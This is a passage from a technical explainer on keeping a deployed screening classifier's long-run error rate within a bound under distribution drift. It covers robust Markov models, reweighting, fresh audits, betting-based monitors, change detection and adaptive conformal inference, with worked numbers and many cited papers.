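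The modeller also has to decide which quantities can drift. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the robust average as the worst case over all transition probabilities near a nominal model, with the reward in each state known. If each regime is one state and its failure probability is the reward, the analysis assumes the failure probabilities are fixed. The modeller can let them drift by splitting each regime into a success state and a failure state, as in the four-state version of the running example. The failure probabilities then become transition probabilities, which can have their own ranges.

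Even a narrow range for a transition probability can allow a large change in a long-run average. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which a state with reward 0 has probability ε per step of moving to a permanent state with reward 1. The long-run average is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is zero. If a classifier could suffer a permanent fault that makes every decision wrong, a fault probability between zero and one in a billion per item would therefore allow a long-run error rate of 100%. Reliable repair removes this problem. If the average repair took 10,000 items, the fault would affect at most about one item in 100,000.

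The ranges are hard to know. Confidence intervals computed from a log, like those of Alasmari and colleagues, measure the uncertainty that comes from limited data. They assume the probabilities are fixed, so they don't account for what an attacker will do next year. The highest monthly value on record is a more relevant guide, but next month's value may be higher.

Operators can sometimes enforce a limit instead of estimating one. If the service admits degraded traffic only up to a sixth of all items, the long-run error rate is at most

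5/6 × 0.2% + 1/6 × 5% = 1%,

however often attacks begin. This requires a way to recognise degraded traffic, and failure probabilities that stay the same within each regime.

### Distance balls around the test distribution

Another approach bounds the distance between the testing and deployment distributions without modeling how the change happens. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, an event with probability q in testing has probability at most q + ε in deployment.

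In the running example, ε can therefore be at most 0.36 percentage points. The rise in attacks moves 14% of items from the ordinary regime to the degraded one, so ε is 0.14 and the bound on the error rate is 14.6%. The true rate is 1.31%. The bound is loose because it covers the case where every extra degraded item is a failure.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, use distance balls to check temporal-logic formulas on aircraft and drones while they are running. They predict the rest of a run with a learned model and compute the margin by which the predicted run satisfies the formula. They measure how much these predictions overstated the margin on a set of simulated runs, then subtract a high percentile of those errors from the margin predicted for the new run. This is a form of conformal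 prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to set an allowance for error that is large enough with a stated probability.

The method can allow for drift by using a higher percentile. If drift is measured by total variation distance, an 80% guarantee with an ε of 0.142 requires roughly the 94th percentile. In the aircraft example, the standard deviation of the altitude noise was 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in deployment. When the method was applied directly to the formula, only the version that allowed for drift reached 80% coverage.

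Once the shift ε is as large as the permitted probability of failure, the method would need a percentile above the 100th, so it returns no useful bound. In a drone simulation, cutting the reference speed from 6 to 5.9 produced an estimated ε of 0.172, which rules out any guarantee above about 83%. A 99% guarantee would require an ε below 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from runs of the deployed system, 500 in the drone study, and note that its exact value is often unknown. But an operator with 500 labelled runs from deployment could calibrate on them directly, and neither approach would cover later drift. The distance is much smaller when measured on the failures themselves, only 0.67 percentage points in the running example, but anyone who can measure it that way already knows the new error rate.

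A record of past shifts is another possible source. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, score how far each year's loans differ from those of recent years in a data set of 1.35 million loans. These scores show how quickly the inputs have moved, but they don't bound future movement or measure changes in how often similar borrowers repay.

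The method of Zhao and colleagues applies only to runs of finite length. A distance ball around whole streams would not help with a long-run rate, because small differences accumulate as a stream grows. Two endless streams of independent failures, with failure rates of 0.636% and 0.637%, are at a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, because their observed failure rates converge to different limits, which distinguish the streams with certainty. A ball large enough to allow any lasting change in the error rate would therefore contain every possible stream.

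A limit on ratios suits rare failures better. If no kind of traffic becomes more than r times as common, and the failure probability on each kind stays the same, the error rate can rise by at most a factor of r. Degraded items became 2.54 times as common, which gives an upper bound of 1.62% on the error rate. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, r would have to be at most 1.57.

### Reweighting old data

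If the ratios are known, labelled data from before the drift can give an estimate of the new error rate. Each old item receives the weight

w(x) = probability of x now / probability of x before.

In the running example, the weight is (10/13)/(10/11) ≈ 0.85 for ordinary items and (3/13)/(1/11) ≈ 2.54 for degraded ones. Before the drift, ordinary failures made up 0.182% of items and degraded failures 0.455%. The reweighted error rate is

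0.85 × 0.182% + 2.54 × 0.455% ≈ 1.31%,

which is correct without a single new label.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 81% of the number of old items. If the degraded share had instead risen from 0.1% to 10%, each degraded item would have a weight of 100, and 10,000 old items would have an effective sample size of about 925. If the old data contained no degraded items, no weighting could make up for their absence.

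The correction also requires no concept drift. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, rely on this assumption when they learn temporal-logic formulas that classify ship and robot movements. They argue that it is natural in their setting because whether a trajectory satisfies a specification depends only on the trajectory and the specification. The same reasoning applies to a screening classifier only while the written policy stays the same.

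Their method returns a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability. It weights each calibration trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. The coverage guarantee holds if the true ratio is used, but they have to estimate it. For each trajectory, they divide the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the old data by the same distance in the new data. They then raise the result to the power of the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, a 10% error in the distance ratio changes the weight by a factor of about 2.6.

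Wang and colleagues clip the weights to a fixed range so that a few items don't dominate. This can remove part of the correction where it matters most. Capping the weights in the running example at 2 would reduce the estimated error rate from 1.31% to about 1.1%. In their experiments, weighted and unweighted calibration gave very similar results, probably because they had already refined the formulas on deployment data. The experiments are therefore a weak test of whether estimated weights can correct a large shift.

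*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on larger shifts. The study used selective prediction, in which a gate releases a classifier's answer only if a confidence score is high enough. Precision is the share of released answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of all items that receive an answer. The target precision was 0.90. The data were requests to a digital assistant, some of them out of scope, meaning they matched none of the tasks the assistant could perform.

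Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the original evaluation pool. When the researchers raised this share to 30%, the old gate's precision fell to 0.753, so about 25% of the released answers were wrong instead of the promised 10%.

| Gate with 30% of requests out of scope | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated with exact ratios | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Recalibrated with estimated ratios | 0.867 | 0.687 |

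Reweighting with exact ratios restored the guarantee, but the gate then answered fewer than half of all requests. With ratios estimated by a second classifier, the gate answered more requests but missed the target. The researchers knew the exact ratios only because they had set the share of out-of-scope requests themselves. An operator would have to estimate this share, and whether a request is out of scope is part of its label.

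Some of the coverage may be lost because there is less data. Priye and colleagues applied the exact ratios by rejection sampling, which discards items until the sample has the right mix. Turning a pool with 6.25% out-of-scope requests into one with 30% means keeping at most 21 of every 100 items. A smaller sample gives wider confidence limits, so the gate has to be stricter to pass the same test.

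They also simulated a conditional shift by turning a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Every density ratio then equals 1, so reweighting has no effect. At a fraction of 5%, recalibration on new labels brought precision to 0.913 with a coverage of 0.517. At 10%, no gate passed certification, so the system stopped answering.

Such a shift can also go unnoticed for a long time. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and tested for a change at 40 checkpoints. At a fraction of 2.5%, it detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

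### Certification on fresh audit samples

With new labels, there is no need to know how large the drift is. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this idea to electricity grids, whose operators need to know whether losing any single line would overload another. Simulating every outage in full takes too long, so a fast approximation gives each outage a danger score, and operators can skip the full simulation for outages that look safe. The skipped outages correspond to the items that a screening classifier passes.

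Manoharan first used past data to set the threshold for skipping outages, so that at most 15% of skipped outages would cause an overload. When the grids came under more stress, that share rose to between 50% and 86% on two of the three test systems. Adjusting the threshold after each result helped, but on the largest system it could not bring the share below about 50%. The approximation gave many dangerous outages the same scores as safe ones, so no threshold could separate them.

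The audited method starts afresh in each time window:

1. Draw a random sample of outages, without regard to their scores, and simulate them in full.
2. Test the possible thresholds from the strictest to the loosest. Accept a threshold if the upper confidence limit on the overload rate among the sampled outages below it is within the budget.
3. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and keep the last one that passed.
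4. Simulate every outage above that threshold in full, and skip the rest.

The overload rate among all outages below the threshold is then within the budget, with the chosen confidence. As in an audit of a batch of decisions, the only randomness is in the choice of the sample, so the guarantee holds regardless of drift or the quality of the scores. Poor scores only increase the number of full simulations.

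In one test, a cost-minimising controller replaced the previous dispatch rule, and the share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. With a threshold calibrated under the old rule, the rate of dangerous outages let through was 16.6%, above the 15% budget. The audited method kept this rate to 4.3%, but it had to simulate 84% of outages in full, compared with 25% to 71% in ordinary operation.

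Smaller budgets require larger audits. If the sample contains no violations, 90% confidence requires at least 15 audited items for a 15% budget and 45 for a 5% budget. The same formula requires 230 items for the 1% bound in the running example. But a classifier with an error rate of 0.636% would get through 230 items without a violation only about 23% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 4,000 random items in every window. If the error rate rose to 1.31%, the classifier would pass this larger audit in fewer than one in a thousand windows.

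As drift pushes a classifier's error rate closer to the limit, certification takes many more labelled answers, even while the classifier still meets the limit. Priye and colleagues calculated how many are needed to certify 50 groups at once against a 10% error limit. An 80% chance of success takes 450 labelled answers per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

Each certificate covers only its own window, but an operator who never stops auditing can extend the guarantee to the long run. The operator divides a total error allowance of 5% among all future windows, in the same way as among the checkpoints of a simulation, and has people decide every item in any window that fails its audit. If the windows are of equal size and those people's own error rate stays within the bound, the long-run error rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the drift. The minimum size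 for a sample without failures grows slowly, from 348 items in the first window to 843 in the twelfth and about 1,260 in the hundredth. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the operator keeps collecting new labels instead of predicting from past data.

The procedure requires labels before the decisions take effect. A grid operator can meet this requirement by finishing the audit before committing to a plan. But a screening classifier usually passes or blocks each item immediately, so if its labels take a month to arrive, a failed audit reveals the breach a month late.

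## Monitoring the bound on the live stream

An audit checks the error rate one window at a time. If labels arrive continuously, an operator can instead test the bound after every decision, using bets like those described earlier for labelled samples. Clustered failures do not invalidate this test, because each bet only needs to be fair given what happened before it.

### A bet against the 1% bound

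Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of wealth. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 5, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the next decision fails with probability 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the failure probability is lower, the gambler loses on average.

| What happens | Items so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
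| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 20 correct decisions | 20 | 0.44 |
| Failure | 21 | 2.19 |
| 10 correct decisions | 31 | 1.45 |
| Failure | 32 | 7.25 |
| 5 correct decisions | 37 | 5.90 |
| Failure | 38 | 29.5 |

With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α = 20, which here happens at item 38. If every item has a failure probability of at most 1% given everything before it, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising an alarm to 5%, however long the stream runs.

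The running example does not meet that condition, because items in the degraded regime fail with probability 5%. If the classifier launched during a degraded regime, three failures in 38 items would not be unusual, and its long-run error rate would still be 0.636%.

However, this bet also tests a weaker condition, that the failure probabilities *average* at most 1%. The expected multiplier is above 1 on items with a failure probability above 1% and below 1 on the rest. If the probabilities average at most 1%, the product of the expected multipliers is at most 1, because a product of positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. So there is at most a 5% chance of an alarm while the average failure probability so far is still within 1%.

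This argument requires the multipliers to stay fixed throughout. A gambler who bet only during degraded spells would grow rich on the running example, even though its average failure probability is well below 1%. Adaptive bets often find evidence faster, but they test whether the failure probability ever exceeds 1% rather than whether its average does.

### What a live interval covers

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct intervals for the same kind of average. Let pᵢ be the probability that item i fails, given everything before it. The intervals cover

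μₜ = (p₁ + … + pₜ)/t,

the average conditional failure probability up to now. They require neither independence nor a constant failure probability. For outcomes of 0 or 1, the simplest formula in the paper gives the observed share of failures plus or minus

0.85 × √((ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t),

and with probability 1 − α the interval is correct at every t. After a million items with 0.636% failures, the 95% interval is 0.42% to 0.85%.

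The hidden-Markov monitor described earlier still had a margin of 1.4 percentage points after 10 million items. Its interval is wider because it estimates the long-run rate and must allow for an unusual mix of regimes in the data, whereas the average μₜ reflects the regimes that actually occurred. Over 10,000 items of the running example, the observed share typically differs from the long-run rate by 0.20 points but from μₜ by only 0.08. The difference between each outcome and pᵢ cannot be predicted from the past, so these differences are uncorrelated even when failures cluster.

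*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) uses the central limit theorem to construct intervals for the same moving average, but their guarantee is only asymptotic.

The guarantee holds at all future times, but the interval at each time uses the outcomes observed by then, so none of these intervals is a forecast of later values.

A monitor can make claims about an infinite future if it assumes more about the system. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) considers properties such as "the ordinary regime always returns eventually", which no finite record can prove or disprove. If the system is a fixed finite Markov chain with a known lower bound on its transition probabilities, the monitor eventually settles on the correct verdict, and its confidence then grows without limit. This guarantee doesn't cover a system that drifts,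 because the chain is then no longer fixed.

### Harmful and benign shifts

Many changes in the inputs barely affect the error rate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) therefore raise an alarm only if the error rate, or another bounded loss, has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate in labelled test data and a lower confidence sequence for the running error rate in deployment. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. To check a fixed bound of 1%, an operator can compare the lower limit with 1% directly.

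The method needs true labels for at least some items, though they may arrive late. If the labeled items are not a random sample, the method tracks the wrong rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that items are independent but let the distribution change from one item to the next. For changing distributions, they use a bound by Howard and colleagues, which also covers dependent failures if μₜ is the quantity of interest.

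In a simulation with two overlapping classes, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85%, by 10 percentage points every 200 items. The method consistently detected the harmful increase in errors. On handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, it found no deterioration on clean images. Of the corruptions tested, only shifting the digit's position was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. On everyday images with three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest consistently caused harm beyond a tolerance of 5 points. Tighter confidence bounds shortened the delay before an alarm.

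They also tried conformal test martingales, which bet on whether each new item's score ranks unusually among the earlier scores. These behaved similarly under slow benign and slow harmful drift, and detected only sharp changes consistently. Their wealth can also fall again once the shifted scores are no longer unusual among the earlier ones.

Ordinary significance tests work poorly when repeated as data arrive, because they raise too many false alarms. In an experiment on detecting drift in AI judges, *Who Drifted* (2026) found that a rolling z-test, which it calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams from one data set and 67% from another. A betting monitor and a calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a classical change detector, both stayed within their false-alarm limits, but the Page–Hinkley test missed a subtle real drift.

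### Why a cumulative average reacts late

If more frequent attacks raise the running example's error rate from 0.636% to 1.31% after a million items, the running average passes 1% only about 1.18 million items later. This is because the classifier makes 3,636 fewer failures than the bound allows before the change, and only about 0.0031 more failures per item than it allows afterwards. An alarm comes later still, because the lower confidence limit has to pass 1%. With the formula of Howard and colleagues, the alarm typically comes 2.5 million items after the change.

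A fixed bet has the same weakness. Suppose the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.31 after each failure and by 0.997 after each correct decision, which suits the new rate exactly. If the bet began when the rate rose, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 6,900 items. If it began a million items earlier, the losses from before the change would delay the alarm until about 3.2 million items after it. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) likewise states that, for monitors of input scores, it is best not to bet before a shift, and any constant bet loses wealth at a rate proportional to its size.

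### Restarting the evidence

The solution is to keep starting new bets. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start one at every item and combine them. Their version of the classical CUSUM procedure needs only one stored number, which it updates by the rule

new wealth = multiplier × max(old wealth, 1).

Old losses therefore never accumulate. With an alarm level of one million, the bet suited to 1.31% would typically raise an alarm about 32,000 items after the change.

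Restarting changes the guarantee to one about how soon a false alarm occurs, because a monitor that restarts forever will eventually raise one. Since each new bet starts with one unit of wealth and is at best fair, the expected combined wealth after any number of items is at most that number. A monitor that waits for a wealth of one million therefore has an average run length, the mean number of items before a false alarm, of at least one million.

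Here, too, every item must have a failure probability of at most 1% given the past. The argument about averages no longer applies, because restarting discards the good items that came before. In the running example, about 335 degraded items are typically enough for the bet with a multiplier of 5 to grow from 1 to one million. About one degraded spell in 29 lasts that long, so this monitor would raise an alarm every few tens of thousands of items even though the long-run rate stayed at 0.636%.

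Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, compare a classifier with its own past instead of with a fixed bound. They compute one confidence sequence forwards from the first item and another backwards from the latest, and raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. This can reveal a rise in the error rate from 0.2% to 0.6%, which a monitor of the 1% bound should ignore.

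The average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. At the usual α of 5%, this lower bound is 8.5 items, and guaranteeing an average of a million items requires an α of about one in two million. In one simulated run, the mean of a noisy measurement rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later. The average delay grows with the inverse square of the size of the change, so a rise half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

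Shekhar and Ramdas also tested a version with only the forward sequence, which raises an alarm when two of its intervals do not overlap. This version limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α, but its detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change. The theory for both versions assumes independent draws from one distribution before the change and from another after it, so clustered failures can again cause false alarms.

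### Windows and discounted averages

Simpler monitors are designed to give old outcomes little or no weight. A fixed window averages the last W outcomes. A discounted average gives the latest outcome a weight of 1 − r and multiplies all older weights by r at every step. A discounted average with r = 0.99998 has the same random variation as a fixed window of 100,000 outcomes.

| Average | Random variation before the change (standard deviation) | Items after the change until its expected value passes 1% |
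|---|---|---|
| All items since launch | 0.02 points | 1,180,000 |
| Window of 100,000 | 0.064 points | 54,000 |
| Discounted, r = 0.99998 | 0.064 points | 39,000 |
| Window of 10,000 | 0.20 points | 5,400 |

The discounted average reacts sooner than the window whose estimates vary equally, because it gives recent items more weight. It also requires storing only one number instead of 100,000 outcomes. The shortest window reacts fastest, but nearly 5% of such windows have an error rate above 1% even without drift.

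*Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that no monitor with finite memory can always decide exactly whether a discounted average lies within a target range. The average can weight future items as well as past ones, so the monitor can wait for later data before giving a verdict on a given moment. But after any finite wait, the average may be so close to a limit of the target range that unseen items could put it on either side.

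Approximate monitoring is possible if wrong verdicts are acceptable when the error rate is very close to the limit. When a monitor starts on a classifier already in service, the outcomes it missed still carry 13.5% of the weight after 100,000 items, with r = 0.99998. With a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points, the operator would have to wait about 426,000 items for every verdict to be guaranteed. Monitoring an average over future items requires the same wait and, in the worst case, a separate running sum for every moment still awaiting a verdict.

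A second limit is statistical error, because the operator usually wants the discounted average of the failure probabilities, which the monitor has to estimate from observed outcomes. This estimate eventually stops improving as more data arrive, because old items lose their weight. For r = 0.99998, the 95% margin at any single moment stays at about 0.43 percentage points, so the monitor could not confirm a breach at 1.31%. Cano and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on this kind of margin by more than a constant factor. The intervals can be tighter when failures are rare, but they also stop shrinking.

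A longer memory makes the discounted average more precise but slower to react to a change. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take a memory about 18 times as long, and the average would then not pass 1% until about 720,000 items after the change.

### Testing the model instead of the failures

A monitor that tracks only failures can wrongly flag a long degraded spell as a breach. A Markov model already allows for such spells, so another option is to test whether the stream remains within the ranges for which a model checker verified the bound.

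The running example limits the probability of entering the degraded regime to 0.2% per ordinary item. A gambler can bet against this limit after each ordinary item, multiplying their wealth by 1.5 if the regime switches and by 0.997/0.998 if it does not. If more frequent attacks raise the probability to 0.3%, the wealth from a bet started at that moment typically reaches 20 after about 18,000 items. The bet requires a record of the regime but no labels.

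*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for general interval models. A bet is fair if its expected multiplier is at most 1 under every distribution that the model allows for the next step. The real process is consistent with the model if its next-step probabilities lie within the model's ranges after every possible history. These probabilities may change at every step and depend on the whole past, so the false-alarm guarantee does not require the process to be Markov or stationary. The paper also proves that, for any valid monitor of these models, there is a betting monitor with the same false-alarm limit that never raises its alarm later.

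Their main example is an agent that moves left or right along a row of cells. In the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips the other way. An unmodelled wind raises the probability of success to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left.

Suppose the agent always tries to move right, and the gambler's multiplier is 1.1 for a move to the right and 0.4 for a slip. The bet is fair, since its highest expected multiplier under the model is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows by

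0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per step, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps. A multiplier of 1/0.85 for a move to the right and zero for a slip has a higher expected value in the wind, 1.12, but loses everything at the first slip.

In practice the gambler does not know about the wind and has to learn which bets work. In a row of 13 cells where the agent chose "left" 90% of the time, the time to an alarm depended heavily on what information the bets used.

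| Information used by the bets | Approximate steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| The true effect of the wind, known in advance | 130 |
| The agent's position before and after the move | 350 |
| Only the probability that the model gave the outcome | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and direction | 2,100 |

Separate estimates are slow because the monitor has to estimate the same wind again in every cell. Bets based only on predicted probabilities, as in *Alignment Monitoring* (2025), combine evidence across cells but can miss a real change. If the agent chooses each direction half the time, the model's errors for the two directions cancel. Outcomes predicted with 25% probability then still occur 25% of the time overall, so these bets cannot detect the wind.

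Kurečka and colleagues propose a method that runs 300 bets side by side, each with randomly chosen settings, and averages their wealth. They tested monitors on 925 combinations of environment, altered model and uncertainty range, using 18 Markov chains and five grid worlds, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps each. In all 148 cases where the real process was consistent with the model, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit.

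The new method missed the change in 5.0% of the runs in which a reference monitor that knew the true probabilities had raised an alarm. Bets based on predicted probabilities missed it in 15.8% of these runs, and separate estimates missed it in 21.5%. In the grid worlds, adding the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which the new method detected the change.

### Betting against a certificate

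An operator can also test a proof of the bound directly. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for safety certificates, which assign each state a number that should not rise on average. The paper's multiplier is 1 + λ × (change in the number), with λ chosen before each step.

The earlier certificate for the running example, with h = 0 in the ordinary regime and h = 5 in the degraded one, has a similar form. The corresponding multiplier is

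1 + λ × (failure + change in h − 0.01).

With λ = 0.024, the start of a degraded spell multiplies the wealth by about 1.12, its end by about 0.88, and a failure by about 1.02. These factors are based on each spell ending soon, so the wealth grows overall only if spells are too frequent, last too long or contain too many failures. If attacks become more frequent just as the bet starts, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 80,000 items. This bet is slower than one on the switching probability, but it also covers changes in the failure probabilities. It requires both labels and a record of the regime.

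### What an alarm or its absence means

An alarm from a model monitor means that the old verification no longer applies, unless it is one of the false alarms that α allows. It does not show that the long-run error rate exceeds 1%. For example, if the model allows attack probabilities from 0.08% to 0.12% per item, a fall to 0.03% also counts as a violation, although it makes the classifier safer. Cao and colleagues likewise interpret their alarms as a loss of statistical support for the certificate, not as a prediction that the system is about to become unsafe.

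The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. If the probability of entering the degraded regime rises to 0.21%, the long-run rate becomes 1.03%, just above the bound. Even with the best fixed multipliers, a bet against the 0.2% limit would need about 1.5 million items to reach 20. A monitor that records only the regimes also misses any change in the failure probabilities. The false-alarm limit α doesn't limit how often a monitor misses real changes, so an operator needs to test this separately, for example by simulating the smallest breach that matters.

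### After an alarm

The operator should decide on the response before deployment. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. Limit the harm. The operator can send degraded traffic to human reviewers or stop accepting it while the investigation runs. In a test by Cao and colleagues on an AI model that controls a robot, linking the alarms to a fixed intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs.

2. Find out what changed and when. A drifting labeller or a faulty regime indicator can set off an alarm while the classifier works as before. The change usually precedes the alarm, so the operator should not treat the alarm time as the start of the problem. Shekhar and Ramdas estimate the time of the change as the point at which the forward and backward intervals are farthest apart, though without a guarantee. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, also estimates it separately from the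 alarm time.

3. Re-estimate the probabilities from new data. The outcomes that caused the alarm are a biased sample, because the monitor stopped when they looked bad. In the short sequence of bets above, 3 failures in 38 items would suggest an error rate of 7.9%. If attacks have become more frequent, the next 110,000 items should contain about 254 switches in each direction. With the failure probabilities unchanged, joint 95% intervals for the two switching probabilities put the long-run rate between about 1.09% and 1.57%.

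4. Check the requirement again by putting the new ranges into the parametric formula or rerunning the model checker. Here the whole range lies above 1%, so the classifier fails. If the range included 1%, the operator would have to collect more data and suspend the claim in the meantime.

5. Restrict or withdraw the claim. The operator could promise 1% only while degraded traffic makes up at most a sixth of all items, or promise 1.6% for all traffic. Both promises assume that the new probabilities last. If the operator cannot recognise degraded traffic and customers will not accept a higher bound, the remaining option is to withdraw the guarantee, with effect from the estimated time of the change.

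A new claim needs a new monitor, built on the new ranges. The operator can keep the total chance of a false alarm within 5% by dividing that 5% among successive monitors, just as one would among the checkpoints of a simulation. A monitor with a smaller share has a higher alarm level, so it takes slightly longer to raise an alarm.

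## Adjusting the classifier so that its average error stays within the bound

An operator can use each labelled result to adjust how the classifier treats the next item, so that its average error moves back towards the target. The impossibility result for monitors, which can only report that the error rate has risen, doesn't apply here because these adjustments affect which items become failures. For this method to work, the classifier must sometimes give an answer that cannot be wrong, such as referring the item to a person.

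### Adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method that most later work builds on. The classifier outputs a set of labels instead of one, and it makes an error when the set omits the correct label. A score measures how badly each label fits the item, for example one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the label. The set contains every label whose score is at or below a threshold, chosen so that a share 1 − αₜ of past correct labels also scored at or below it. A lower level αₜ therefore gives larger sets.

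A screening classifier has two labels, harmful and harmless. A set with one label is a decision, a set with both labels goes to a reviewer to decide, and an empty set counts as an error.

Ordinary conformal prediction keeps the level fixed at the target α. Each set then contains the correct label with probability of about 1 − α, provided that every ordering of the items is equally likely, a condition that drift breaks. Gibbs and Candès therefore adjust the level after each labelled item:

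αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, an error lowers the level by 0.495 percentage points and a correct set raises it by 0.005 points.

The guarantee follows from three observations:

1. If the level is below 0, the set contains every label, so no error can occur and the level rises. Since each step is smaller than γ, the level never falls below −γ.
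2. If the level is above 1, the set is empty, so an error occurs and the level falls. It therefore never exceeds 1 + γ.
3. Adding up T updates gives αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ(αT − number of errors) at t = T.

Rearranging the last equation shows that the average error differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof uses no probabilities, so the bound holds for every sequence, including one with drift, clustered failures or inputs chosen by an attacker. If *fail* means that the set omits the correct label, every path satisfies G^0.99 ¬fail.

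### Choosing the step size

For a 1% target, a starting level of 1% and 10,000 items, the bound is about 2 percentage points with γ = 0.005 and 0.2 points with γ = 0.05. The 2-point bound is larger than the target itself mainly because it also allows for an average below the target. The level never falls below −γ, so the number of errors beyond the permitted 1% is at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, however long the stream is. With γ = 0.005 this is 3, so the first 10,000 items contain at most 103 errors.

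| Step size γ | Bound on the gap after 10,000 items | Most errors beyond the permitted 1% | Items with every label after an error at a level of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 19.8 points | 21 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.99 points | 3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 points | 1 | 79 |
| 1 | 0.02 points | 1 | 98 |

The last column shows the drawback of a large step. With γ = 0.05, one error moves the level from 1% to −3.95%, and the classifier outputs both labels for the next 79 items. If an error occurred each time the level returned to 1%, reviewers would receive 79% of the traffic.

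Gibbs and Candès used a step size of γ = 0.005 to predict stock volatility with a 10% target error rate. The error rate over 500-day windows stayed near the target, whereas with a fixed level it strayed far from the target for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With a 1% target, however, a single error at this step size lowers the level from 1% to about 0.5%. A step size of 0.0005 makes the level change more smoothly but more slowly, so the same drop takes ten more errors than the target permits. Gibbs and Candès's theory suggests a step size proportional to the square root of how fast the ideal level moves, but an operator doesn't know that speed.

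The update also raises a good classifier's error rate to the target. In the running example, where 0.636% of single-label decisions fail, the level would rise until some sets were empty and the error rate reached 1%. An operator who has promised an error rate of at most 1% can avoid this by always including the most likely label and capping the level. The limit of 3 extra errors still holds, because it depends only on the level never falling below −γ.

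A cap also limits how many errors can occur in a stretch of items. Without one, the level can climb to 1 during an easy period, and the next stretch may then contain about 200 errors beyond the permitted 1%. With γ = 0.005 and a cap of 5%, any 10,000 consecutive items contain at most 111 errors.

### A useless rule that meets the target

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this kind of guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream. A rule that outputs every label on 99% of items and no labels on the other 1% has an average error of 1% without using the inputs. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that such a rule satisfies the coverage bound on any data. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove in *Optimal training-conditional regret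 for online conformal prediction* that a method can hit the target average exactly even if every set it outputs is either empty or contains all the labels.

Adaptive conformal inference comes close to this rule when γ = 1. Methods that tune their own step size can also rely on uninformative sets. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) tested one such method on American Express share prices with a 95% coverage target. The method's intervals contained the true price on 95.6% of days, but at least 10% of them were infinitely wide.

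For a screening service, the difference is in how many items reviewers must check. After attacks become more frequent, the running example fails on 1.31% of items. Sending about 27% of degraded items (6.2% of all items) to reviewers who make no mistakes would lower this to 1%. The useless rule sends reviewers 99% of all items and fails on the remaining 1%.

### Stronger guarantees and their limits

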